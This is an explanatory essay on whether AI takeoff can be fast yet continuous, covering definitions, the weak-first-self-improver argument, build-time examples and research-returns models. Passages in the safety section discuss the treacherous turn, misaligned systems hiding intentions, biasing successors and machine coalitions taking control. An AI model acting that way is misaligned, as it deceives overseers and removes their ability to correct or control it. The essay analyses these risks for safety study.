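# Can AI takeoff be fast and still continuous if the first self-improving system is weak at self-improvement?

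## What "continuous", "fast" and "self-improving" mean

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. People have argued since the 1960s about whether such a period will come and what it would look like. Much of the argument is about AI systems that can do AI research. These would yield better AI systems, which would then do the research better, in a loop called *recursive self-improvement*. In one view, the loop ends in a sudden leap by a single machine. In another, the first systems able to take part in it are bad at it, slightly better ones follow, and progress becomes very fast without any one system or project leaping ahead of the rest. Authors use some of the terms in this debate differently, so it is hard to judge between the two views without first clarifying those terms.

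"Fast" and "slow" cause the most confusion because writers define them differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and forecasting of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate took place, describes a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale and soft on LessWrong's, and other authors would call it fast.

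### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument needs a step Good left implicit, which is that the process has to repeat, with each system building another that is better at building than itself.

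Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. If we assume such a machine, there is little left to dispute. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has said that people who work on AI safety roughly agree that progress will already be very quick by the time AI reaches human level. They disagree about what happens before then, and Good's argument does not cover machines that fall just short of his definition.

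Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a reason to expect a sharp break. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, of 1 December 2008, holds that a process able to improve other processes should, when turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise. In ordinary progress, he reasoned, the improver stays much the same. Evolution improved brains without being improved by them, and human brains stay roughly as they were while they improve technology. Once an AI rewrites its own design, each gain also changes the improver, so gains either lead to more gains or peter out. Steady progress like that seen in history would require returns to diminish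 at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

That argument is about what the loop does once it has closed. A sharp break also requires the loop to close suddenly, which is where the definition of self-improvement matters. Ord uses the term for everything from research in which people still do almost all the work to research in which AI does all of it. He includes systems that edit their own files and systems that build new ones from scratch, as well as loops that only speed up progress by some multiple and loops that fizzle out. Under a definition this wide, self-improvement need not begin on a particular day. The definition also covers a *weak self-improver*, a system that speeds up AI research only a little beyond what people achieve without it. Whether such systems come first is a separate question.

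### Three measures of continuity

Writers on takeoff call AI development continuous if it goes roughly as its past would have led people to expect, though they differ in what they compare with the past. This is looser than the mathematical sense, in which a curve is continuous if it has no gaps. Nearly everything physical is continuous in that sense, so it would be useless here.

One comparison is between the *frontier*, the best system anyone has at a given date, and its own earlier trend. Suppose the best score on some test has risen by 5 points a year for a decade, and next year's best system scores 55 points above this year's. That step equals eleven years of progress at the old rate. A step much larger than the trend predicted is a *discontinuity*. Years of earlier progress are a convenient unit for its size because the count stays the same when the scale changes. Ord gives the example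 of chess programs. Their progress is roughly linear in Elo points, the usual chess rating, and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, since Elo is essentially the logarithm of those odds. The same progress can therefore look steady on one scale and explosive on the other. A ten-year step has the same size on both, provided that one extends the earlier trend as a straight line in Elo and as an exponential in the odds.

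Measuring in years does not settle which trend to extend, though. World output over the last ten thousand years fits a hyperbola fairly well, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising. The Industrial Revolution continues that curve but breaks sharply from the trend of the centuries just before it. Go is a smaller example. Before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional player, some specialists had thought this was a decade away. Yet in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Progress slowed after that, and someone who repeated his calculation shortly before AlphaGo would probably have predicted a later date. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued that a proper trend should account for the extra effort, data and hardware that went into the problem, and that AlphaGo's departure from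 such a trend is not obvious. Others who know the case still count it as a discontinuity. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a jump in spending is part of the trend or explains the break.

Progress can also be compared from one system to the next. If ability doubles every four months, a developer that releases a system every four months will make each one twice as able as the last, while a developer that releases one a year will make each one eight times as able, even though the yearly trend at the frontier is the same. Some jump between systems is unavoidable because each round of self-improvement takes time, potentially months or years, so Ord describes capability as rising in a staircase. He also lists larger jumps between releases among the dangers of self-improvement, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harmful effects of intermediate systems.

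The last comparison is between the leading project and the second. A discovery that every project learns about at the same time could break the frontier's trend without changing the gap between these two. The gap can also be large, or grow, while the frontier stays on trend.

In an example from Ord, the measures give different results. Suppose AI help speeds up progress tenfold along the path people would have followed alone, so that a decade of progress takes a year. If the speed-up starts overnight, the frontier is nine years ahead of the old trend after twelve months. But if releases are frequent, no system has to be much better than the one before, and if every project has the same help, followers stay the same number of releases behind. The curve has a kink, where the rate of progress changes suddenly but the level does not. Some writers also count a kink as a discontinuity, which explains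 a fair amount of the misunderstanding in this debate.

### Barnett's definition and Christiano's test

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, calls a takeoff continuous if the development of powerful AI roughly follows what one would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. He also describes it as a takeoff in which no single project ever jumps ahead and creates an AI much more competent than any earlier project's. This second description is narrower, because a sudden discovery shared with every project at once could break the past trend without putting any one project ahead. Still, the two conditions usually go together. Barnett preferred "continuous" to "slow" or "soft" because he thought the time from human-level AI to superintelligence mattered less than whether single projects break earlier trends.

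Christiano had proposed a test in 2018 based on economic growth instead. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because output also doubles over any four years that contain a one-year doubling.

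An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%, so even a "slow" takeoff would change the world more quickly than anyone has ever seen. If world output grows by 5%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is slow because output had already risen by a factor of 2.1 in the first four. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 10% and 40% before the doubling, the factor is only 1.6, and the takeoff is fast.

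Output might follow the second sequence if ability rises along its old trend, several projects are close together, and firms and regulators take years to put the systems to use. The takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's test and continuous by Barnett's definition. A takeoff can also be slow by Christiano's test and discontinuous by Barnett's definition. This would happen if ordinary AI products first doubled world output in four years, and one laboratory then happened to find a method that put it fifteen years ahead of everyone else.

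Measured output can also fail to track ability because of how statisticians calculate it. Suppose AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone. The basket's price falls from 1 to 0.55. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the price falls to about 0.50, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely changes the figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has also objected that AI could bring the world past a point of no return before economic growth speeds up at all. Anyone can check Christiano's test against published statistics, which is an advantage, but Barnett's definition better fits a question about the self-improvement loop, because that loop acts on ability.

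### How a continuous change can be fast

Barnett's example of quick and continuous progress is the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which one neural network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. According to Barnett, no project leapt ahead by a huge margin. Each paper built on the last with small improvements and more computing power, and the improvements came quickly. He expected GAN video to progress the same way, from short low-resolution clips to high definition. High-definition GAN video in late 2019, when he was writing, would have been unusual, and he would have counted it as a break.

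One reader of Barnett's post objected that face generation only became a target in 2014. The reader argued that papers on GANs then went from a few to thousands a year, computing budgets jumped, and researchers made easy improvements that had been available for some time. AI in general is already a target, so it need not see a similar jump in progress. Barnett replied that he had meant the example to illustrate fast continuous change, not to show that AI as a whole would behave this way. He allowed that there may have been a discontinuity at the start, in 2014. His limited use of the example seems right, because the GAN case shows that change can be both fast and continuous in one narrow field over four years, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

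### Total power in a millisecond

A sceptic about the distinction proposed a harder case. In a world much like the present one, someone runs a piece of code that gains total cosmic power within a millisecond, and somebody later argues that this was continuous improvement, only very steep. The sceptic asked what evidence could show that person wrong. At a fine enough scale, the sceptic said, there are only smoothly changing physical quantities, and on the timescale of evolution the passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instant whatever happens.

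If an AI rose to total power within a millisecond in a world like the present one, that would be a discontinuity on all three measures, even if its power grew smoothly during that millisecond. The definitions depend on what the trend predicted, not on whether the curve has a gap, and no reasonable extrapolation the evening before would have predicted total power the next day. The AI would also be far ahead of the previous best system and every other project.

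Change the run-up and the verdict can change. Suppose systems near human level had begun to automate most tasks over a year or two and had grown frighteningly able over the last couple of weeks. Then the final leap might belong to a trend, and one would need details of how ability had been growing. In the extreme, let each doubling of ability take half as long as the one before, and let the first take two years. After 36 doublings the next takes less than a millisecond, and an observer who had spotted the pattern would have expected it. But by then ability would have risen almost seventy-billion-fold in four years, and nobody could mistake that world for the present one. (Nor is there a known mechanism for it. The shortest feedback loop that Ord lists, redesigning the software scaffold around a model, takes seconds, and he expects such loops to saturate quickly on their own.)

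So to judge whether a takeoff was continuous, we need to know what happened in the years and weeks before the last stretch, as well as how steep that stretch was. That includes whether earlier systems that tried to improve themselves had made progress or had each stalled.

### What continuity buys for safety

*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* says the main practical question in the debate is whether people will have enough time to react and fix problems as they arise. It adds that continuity is relevant to whether self-improvement happens and whether someone gains a *decisive strategic advantage* (a lead large enough to impose their will on everyone else), but doesn't settle either question.

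Barnett explains the connection through the "treacherous turn". An AI whose goals its developers would reject has a reason to behave well while it is weak, then turn on them once they can no longer modify it. Developers could be extremely cautious and try to ensure that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could deal with such systems as they appear, by shutting down any deployed system they notice pursuing goals they didn't intend. If one system suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest of civilisation, only the cautious approach is available, and it has to work the first time. Under continuity, no single system is more powerful than all earlier projects combined, and the AIs that monitor it are only slightly weaker than it is. Failures should then look more like a bad product launch (Barnett's example is Windows Vista) than a conquest.

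For the same reason, governments might want to know early which kind of takeoff they are in. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for monitoring that can detect discontinuities, not just extrapolate trends. They consider the most relevant leading indicator to be how much AI speeds up AI research.

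A comment under Barnett's post makes a good argument against the strategy of fixing faults as they show up. A misaligned system that is too weak to win has no reason to rebel, so it can keep working, subtly bias its successors, and wait. If the usual way of building AI produces misaligned systems, most systems will eventually be misaligned, and developers cannot simply use them to police the others. Commercial incentives make this worse. Systems that cannot yet take over still mostly do as they are told, so each firm that deploys more of them earns a great deal and adds only a little to the shared risk. Control could pass from people to a coalition of machines once enough are deployed, at a threshold that is hard to predict, even if no single machine ever jumped in capability.

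The same commenter granted that continuity gives more warning, because some of the weaker systems will presumably rebel too early. Barnett argued that unsuccessful defections will come before the first successful one, and that developers can learn from them. He would already count a system as successful if it could hide its intentions indefinitely. His answer depends on two conditions that continuity alone doesn't guarantee. The weak systems must also be bad at hiding their intentions, and repairs must remove the cause of a fault instead of teaching later systems to avoid the one behaviour that revealed it.

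A continuous takeoff always includes intermediate systems, but it doesn't guarantee that people will have enough time to study them. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's response. In his example of a tenfold speedup in capabilities, if safety researchers took a year to understand a fault, it would still be there after what used to be a decade of progress.

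## The argument that a weak self-improver comes first

People usually manage a poor version of a new technology before they manage a good one. Several writers on AI have applied this observation to systems that can do AI research. They have mostly made the case in a sentence or two and left some of the steps out. In full, it looks like this:

1. Several projects want an AI system that can improve AI.
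2. The first such system to exist will be the one with the shortest *build time*, which is how long a project needs to produce a system of a given quality.
3. Better self-improvers take longer to build, so the first one will be weak.
4. Slightly better ones will follow soon.
5. Each of them therefore adds only a modest advantage over the people and machines already at work.

Conclusion: progress may become very fast, but it will be continuous.

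Suppose that a dozen possible systems would each speed up AI research, the worst by 5% and the best tenfold, and that several projects would want any of them. The system that needs the least work will appear first, because a project gains nothing by ignoring it while working on a better one. If better systems need more work, the first will be the one that gives a 5% speedup.

Few people would dispute that several projects want such a system. Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, write that the leading AI companies are competing to automate AI research, even though the companies seem increasingly uneasy about succeeding. More than 1,300 staff across all the US frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research.

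Weak self-improvers are also fairly easy to find. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of debates between Christiano, Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers, gives the example of Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned plain-language descriptions into code. Some of the programmers who used it were presumably building AI, so it improved AI research in a basic sense, but no intelligence explosion followed.

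Under a definition as wide as Ord's, a tool that completes lines of code already counts as a self-improver, so the first self-improver is almost certain to be weak. But this is only because the definition is so wide, and it implies very little about the system that comes after.

### Who made the argument

The general claim goes back at least to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He wrote that for most things people try to do, it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version. He argued that if many people are trying, and the worse version is easier and almost as good, someone will find it before anyone finds the better one. He then applied this to the feedback loop and predicted that AI which is "mediocre at self-improvement" will come before AI which is great at it.

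Christiano expected developers to build the intermediate systems because doing so would be profitable. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. So competition should fill the gaps between weak and strong systems, as long as investors can see the profit. *MIRI Conversations* illustrates the point with a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales leap overnight, but only because the company had ignored an obvious source of profit for years. Christiano doubts that AI developers will be so careless about AI that improves AI.

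Christiano has also argued that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it should be improving itself at about the same pace as people were. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress a month, and AI's contribution grows gradually from nothing. AI becomes the larger contributor when it passes one unit a month, and progress is then about twice as fast as before. AI would have overtaken people long before it could contribute a hundred units a month. This is a good reason not to expect a hundredfold speed-up at the handover, but it assumes that AI's contribution grows gradually, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

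In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett applied the same idea to Good's argument. He wrote that by the time anyone has an ultraintelligent machine, there will already be a "not-quite-ultraintelligent machine", so the new machine's advantage over humanity and its existing machines together will be modest. For example, a machine that does research ten times as fast as all human researchers would far outpace them, but if machines that work nine times as fast are already in use, it would be only about 11% faster than those machines.

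Barnett considered the objection that a modest advantage would compound into a large one because growth is exponential. He replied that economies also grow exponentially, so the objection would apply to any system with a positive feedback loop. He added that one party can end up with a large advantage even if no project surges forward. His reply supports calling takeoff continuous, but it doesn't show that the advantage will stay modest for long.

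Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described the path more concretely in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He expected an AI twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then one four times. This might happen because a single system kept learning, or because one system designed another that started out less capable but learned faster, and so overtook it more or less continuously. He would have worried about a world that had twice-human AI for a few months until someone suddenly deployed an AI ten thousand times as capable as a human. He stressed that the gradual path is "not necessarily slow in calendar time".

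The wording closest to the numbered argument is in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who was a guest alongside Shah, gave the argument and credited Christiano. Shlegeris said that if being good at self-improvement turns out to be really helpful, then before you have a system that is really good at it, you have one that is kind of good at it. Anyone who still expects a leap then has to posit an additional discontinuity, because self-improvement alone can't explain why a system suddenly became so good at it.

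Shah added that people already improve themselves, for example with productivity techniques. An AI might have the further advantage of reading and editing its own weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Still, some system will be somewhat good at this before any system is very good at it. Perhaps an AI will reach human levels of self-improvement when it is otherwise about as able as a rat. In that case, Shah said, the steep part of the curve would come earlier, but the curve would still be continuous.

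That last phrase is too weak for the argument, because a rise to total power within a millisecond could also be continuous at every point. Shah gave a more useful description earlier in the episode, in terms of the yearly rate of progress. In a gradual takeoff, AI improves by one unit in the first year, then by two, three and five in the following years. In a discontinuous takeoff, it improves by one unit, then two, then twenty or a hundred.

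Neither guest thought the argument settled the matter. Shah put the chance of a gradual takeoff at 95% if human-level AI arrived within a couple of decades, about 80% if it took three to five decades, and 65% to 70% if it took centuries, because a longer wait leaves more time for a completely new approach. Shlegeris said about 70%, and thought it plausible that a new approach could reach human level quickly. Shah replied that the usual argument would soon apply to the new approach too. Once many people work on something, they make the easy improvements early, leaving fewer large ones for a single project to find. The argument would fail for a new approach only if that approach led to human-level AI almost immediately.

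### How often the worse version comes first

Christiano made his claim about most things, not all, so it matters how common the exceptions are. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* reports that AI Impacts examined 38 trends in the history of technology and found ten events that were clearly large discontinuities. AI Impacts chose trends that might contain a break, so these numbers don't show the usual rate. Nuño Sempere tried to estimate that rate from a less selective set of technologies and got 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be lower, maybe as low as 5%. Gradual progress is more likely at either rate, but I would hardly call a break surprising at 24%.

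Some of the breaks are less relevant to AI than they look. In the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun, which fired shells more than 40 kilometres up, six times the previous height record for a man-made object, but was not much use as a weapon. A self-improving system could similarly break the record on some test of research skill without speeding up research much.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a harder case for the argument. It broke the trend in crossing times because the first aeroplane that could make the journey was much faster than the fastest ships. Worse aeroplanes had existed for years, but they lacked the range to cross the ocean, so they never appeared in the record. If the Wright brothers' 1903 machine had been able to cross, it would have been only a little faster than a ship, and the trend would probably not have broken. Crossing times therefore jumped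 even though slightly worse versions had come first, as Christiano's claim predicts they would.

### Years before, or an hour before

Yudkowsky's objection to the step from weak systems to continuous progress is mostly about time. In a discussion of *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he could accept that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement comes before AI which is great at it. But he said "before" might mean five days, and Christiano's conclusion needs something more like five years. Physicists in Chicago had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction only about an hour before they had the first one that could.

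His other example was human history. People took around 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution. The equivalent period in AI development might last a month, or possibly an hour.

He also objected that a small difference in quality can make a very large difference in results. If each neutron in a pile leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction dies out. At 1.001, it grows until something stops it. This is true, but how soon the difference shows depends on the length of a generation. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles after roughly 690 generations, which is a short time in a pile, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second. If a generation of AI systems took a month, the same doubling would take almost 58 years. The comparison therefore supports a sudden takeoff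 only if generations of AI are very short, or if later systems soon push the factor well above 1.001.

### Three systems and their build times

A small example shows the difference between claiming that the first system is weak and claiming that the next is only slightly better. Suppose a project could build three self-improving systems. We measure the work each needs by how many months it would take people without AI help. The *research speed-up* is how many times faster research goes with a system's help. Assume that work on one system counts fully towards the next, and that the speed-up applies to all of the research as soon as a system is ready.

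| System | Research speed-up | Work needed | Arrives at month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.1 | 24 months | 24 |
| Middling | 1.5 | 27 months | 26.7 |
| Strong | 5 | 36 months | 32.7 |

People build the weak system without AI help and finish it at month 24. The middling system needs another three months' worth of work, which takes 2.7 months at 1.1 times the old speed. The strong system then needs nine more months' worth, which takes six months at 1.5 times the old speed. People alone would have finished the strong system at month 36, so AI help brings it forward by 3.3 months.

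The step from 1.5 to 5 is still rather large. Suppose the project can also build a system with a speed-up of 2 after 30 months' worth of work, and one with a speed-up of 3 after 33. The five systems then arrive at about months 24, 26.7, 28.7, 30.2 and 31.2. Each step takes less time than the one before, but none is a large jump in speed-up, which is the kind of path the argument predicts.

Such a path could still be alarming. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbours but nobody would want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

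If the strong system in the three-system example needs only 24.5 months' worth of work instead of 36, the weak one still arrives first, at month 24. Only half a month's worth of work then remains, so the strong system arrives at about month 24.5. The research speed-up goes from 1.1 to 5 in two weeks, and the project never needs to build the middling system.

The weak system contributed almost nothing to this jump. Without the feedback loop, people would have built the strong system at month 24.5, and the weak system's help in those two weeks saved them less than a day and a half. The jump happened because a much better system took hardly any more work to build than a poor one.

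Having the intermediate systems available doesn't guarantee a gradual path either. Suppose the weak, middling and strong systems need 24, 24.2 and 24.5 months' worth of work. The project builds them in that order, but it goes from the weak system to the strong one in about twelve days. If its nearest competitor is two months behind, that competitor won't even have a weak system when the leader finishes the strong one.

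Widely spaced build times aren't enough on their own, because there may be no system to build in between. If the original example had no middling system and the strong one still required 36 months' worth of work, the project would have the weak system for almost eleven months before the speed-up jumped from 1.1 to 5, at about month 34.9. People would have plenty of time to study the weak system, but they might learn little from it about the strong one.

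The first system is weak in every version of the example, but only some versions are continuous. The argument also has to assume that each system is only slightly better than the last, and that systems are built far enough apart in time that a project doesn't pass through several levels of quality almost at once. Without both assumptions, it doesn't follow that each new system adds only a modest advantage.

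Christiano's claim about slightly worse versions supports the view that successive systems differ only slightly in quality, provided that it holds all the way up and not just for the first system. It is much weaker evidence about how far apart in time they are built. In his argument about money, he assumes a six-month gap between an AI that could transform the world and one that could take it over. Yudkowsky imagined a project that gets an exciting result and immediately gives the system ten times as much computing power. If a weak system needs only extra hardware to become a strong one, the two could be built very close together. Christiano's reasoning suggests that someone would already have bought that hardware to profit from a weaker system. That is less likely if the early result was too poor to persuade anyone to pay for it.

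## How weak and strong self-improvement change the pace of progress

The speed-ups in the three-system example were assumptions. A model of research can show where a speed-up comes from and whether it will lead to further speed-ups or fade. Most recent work on this question adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology in general.

### Building the model

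Let S stand for the quality of AI software. S is easiest to think of as efficiency, so doubling S lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers of the same skill. The proportional growth rate of S is written g, so a g of 0.1 a year means S grows by roughly 10% a year.

When only people do the research, the growth rate might be kH^λ, where H is the amount of human research effort, k is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding labour. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ = 0.5, because the researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

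Ideas also get harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. Multiplying the growth rate by S^(−β) accounts for this. With β (beta) = 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate unless more researchers join.

Finally, the software does some of the research. If each unit of software supplies *a* units of research labour, total labour is H + aS, and the growth rate is

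g = k(H + aS)^λ · S^(−β)

S appears twice in this equation, with opposite effects. Better software adds labour, but it also means the easier improvements have already been made. Computing power stays fixed, so all progress has to come from better software.

### From weak to strong

The system is a weak self-improver while the labour that software supplies, aS, is small compared with the labour that people supply, H. Research speeds up by a factor of (1 + aS/H)^λ, so software that supplies a tenth as much labour as people do makes research at most 1.1 times as fast.

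Once aS is much larger than H, people's contribution hardly matters, and the growth rate g is proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is less than β. With λ = 1, a tenfold rise in S multiplies the growth rate by 1.58 if β = 0.8 and by 0.56 if β = 1.25.

The table follows both cases from a weak start. Human effort stays fixed, and growth is relative to its starting rate.

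| Software quality | AI share of research labour | Growth rate if β = 0.8 | Growth rate if β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.37 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.57 | 0.009 |

Even when β = 0.8, growth slows at first. It speeds up only once AI's share of the labour, multiplied by λ, exceeds β. Here, AI must supply more than 80% of the labour, which corresponds to a fivefold research speed-up. A project could have a weak self-improver for a long time, see its progress slow, and wrongly conclude that it will keep slowing. When β = 1.25, AI's share would have to exceed 125%, which is impossible, so growth never speeds up.

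Hiring can make the acceleration start earlier. If the workforce grows at a constant rate, progress without AI help settles at the rate where new staff offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With β = 0.8, software then grows 1.25 times as fast as the workforce. AI labour therefore grows faster than human labour, and even a small contribution from it raises software growth slightly above the earlier rate. This case may be closer to the present situation, since the leading companies have been hiring quickly.

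Suppose that in the strong phase AI does practically all the research, β = 0.8, and S is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. The growth rate doubles after about 2.3 years and reaches ten times its starting value after about 4.1. If β is 0.53 instead, the tenfold rise takes about 1.7 years. Neither case involves a sudden jump, but both would be too fast for any institution that plans by the decade to keep up.

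### The handover from people to AI

Christiano's crossover argument, that AI should be improving itself at about the human pace when it takes over, fits this model. AI takes over when aS equals H. With λ = 1, research at that moment goes exactly twice as fast as it would with people alone, whatever the values of *a* and β.

If AI contributes x times as much to research as people do, the research speed-up is 1 + x. If x starts at 0.1 and doubles every five months, the speed-up is 1.1 at the start, then 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6 at five-month intervals. AI's contribution overtakes people's after about 16.6 months, between the last two of those figures, but a graph of progress would show nothing special at that date.

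Fifteen months after the speed-up reaches 2.6, it is 13.8. Over the whole 35 months, research makes as much progress as people alone would have made in about ten and a half years. The fixed doubling time is a simplification, because in the model it depends on how fast software is improving, and therefore on β.

Some of Christiano's readers have objected that the best method at a given time need not be the one that improves fastest. They argue that few people work on a faster-improving method while it is still worse. When it catches up, money and researchers move to it, and the researchers find many easy improvements. On this view, people who invested in better horses had little reason to study early cars until cars suddenly mattered.

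The objection is compatible with the crossover argument, as a second example shows. This example keeps the method whose x starts at 0.1 and doubles every five months, and adds a neglected one whose x starts at 0.001 and doubles every month. Projects use whichever is better. The speed-up is 1.3 at month 8, when the old method is still ahead. It reaches 2.0 at month 10 and 9.2 at month 13, by which time the old method would have given only 1.6. AI still overtakes people at a speed-up of two, but it goes from weak to strong in about five months, even though the example leaves out the extra researchers who would switch to the new method. So the crossover argument limits how large the speed-up is when AI overtakes people, but does little to determine how long it stays near that level.

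Christiano accepts that faster-improving methods exist and often win. He replies that they usually perform poorly at first, in public view, as cars did, and that large jumps are uncommon even in algorithm design. He roughly guessed that a tenth of progress on algorithmic problems people care about comes from big jumps, and less where more people are working. His argument therefore depends on whether a promising way of automating AI research could stay neglected. That seems less likely now that every leading company is looking for one, although a method can also stay neglected because nobody has thought of it.

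### The time one round takes

When λ exceeds β and AI does the research, the equation implies that S reaches infinity at a definite date, about four and a half years away with β = 0.8 and the starting pace used above. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. People who use such models usually think the models describe some stretch of progress well and then stop applying.

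He criticizes the equation for assuming that each small improvement immediately contributes to the next, although each pass around the loop takes time. He calls the length of one pass the *generation time*.

If generation time has a minimum, S cannot reach infinity by any date, no matter how large the improvements are, because only a finite number of passes fit into the available time and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that S reaches infinity in finite time if and only if passes shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period and capability does not level off. For example, passes of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all fit into two years, but passes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, would not fit into any finite period, because their sum grows without limit.

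The effect is large in the β = 0.8 example. Suppose each pass takes four months, and software improves during a pass at the rate set by its quality at the start. After 14 passes, or four years and eight months, the version with passes has reached about 1,100 times its starting level, while the continuous equation has already gone to infinity. The delay therefore slows overall growth, but the steps between systems still get bigger, with the first new system 1.4 times as good as its predecessor and the fourteenth 2.3 times as good.

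Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, while improving pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months. Ord thinks it very unlikely that all the important loops can shrink towards zero. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Progress would start at the exponential rate that people achieve, speed up as AI shortens the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

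He also warns against reading too much into growth rates that rise for a while. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity at a fixed date. Measurements over a limited range also can't prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because returns may be weak at one level and strong at a later one. The slow start in the table above is a mild case of this. For the same reason, he suggests that regulators might ask companies to report their generation times.

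### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether λ exceeds β is partly an empirical question. Researchers usually combine the two into one number, r = λ/β, called the *returns to research*. Fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The two cases in the table have r = 1.25 and r = 0.8.

We can estimate r from historical periods of steady progress, when growth in research effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of ideas. In such periods, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software triples in a year while research effort doubles, r is about 1.6.

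In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the two rates across several fields. For language models, they started from an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running a model of given quality had halved roughly every 3.6 months since late 2021, though some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settled on an estimate that efficiency doubled every six months. Efficiency probably grew faster than the number of researchers, so they concluded that r is probably above 1.

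In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were very wide and extended below 1. They stressed that the data on both research inputs and outputs are poor.

These estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson rely heavily on the same earlier set of estimates. Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they use for experiments. If that computing power has grown faster than the number of researchers, headcounts understate the growth of research effort and lead to overestimates of r.

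Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Both conditions are demanding. They write that compute, data, tasks that resist automation and slow processes such as training runs could all limit progress, and they describe the evidence on these as mixed, indirect or missing.

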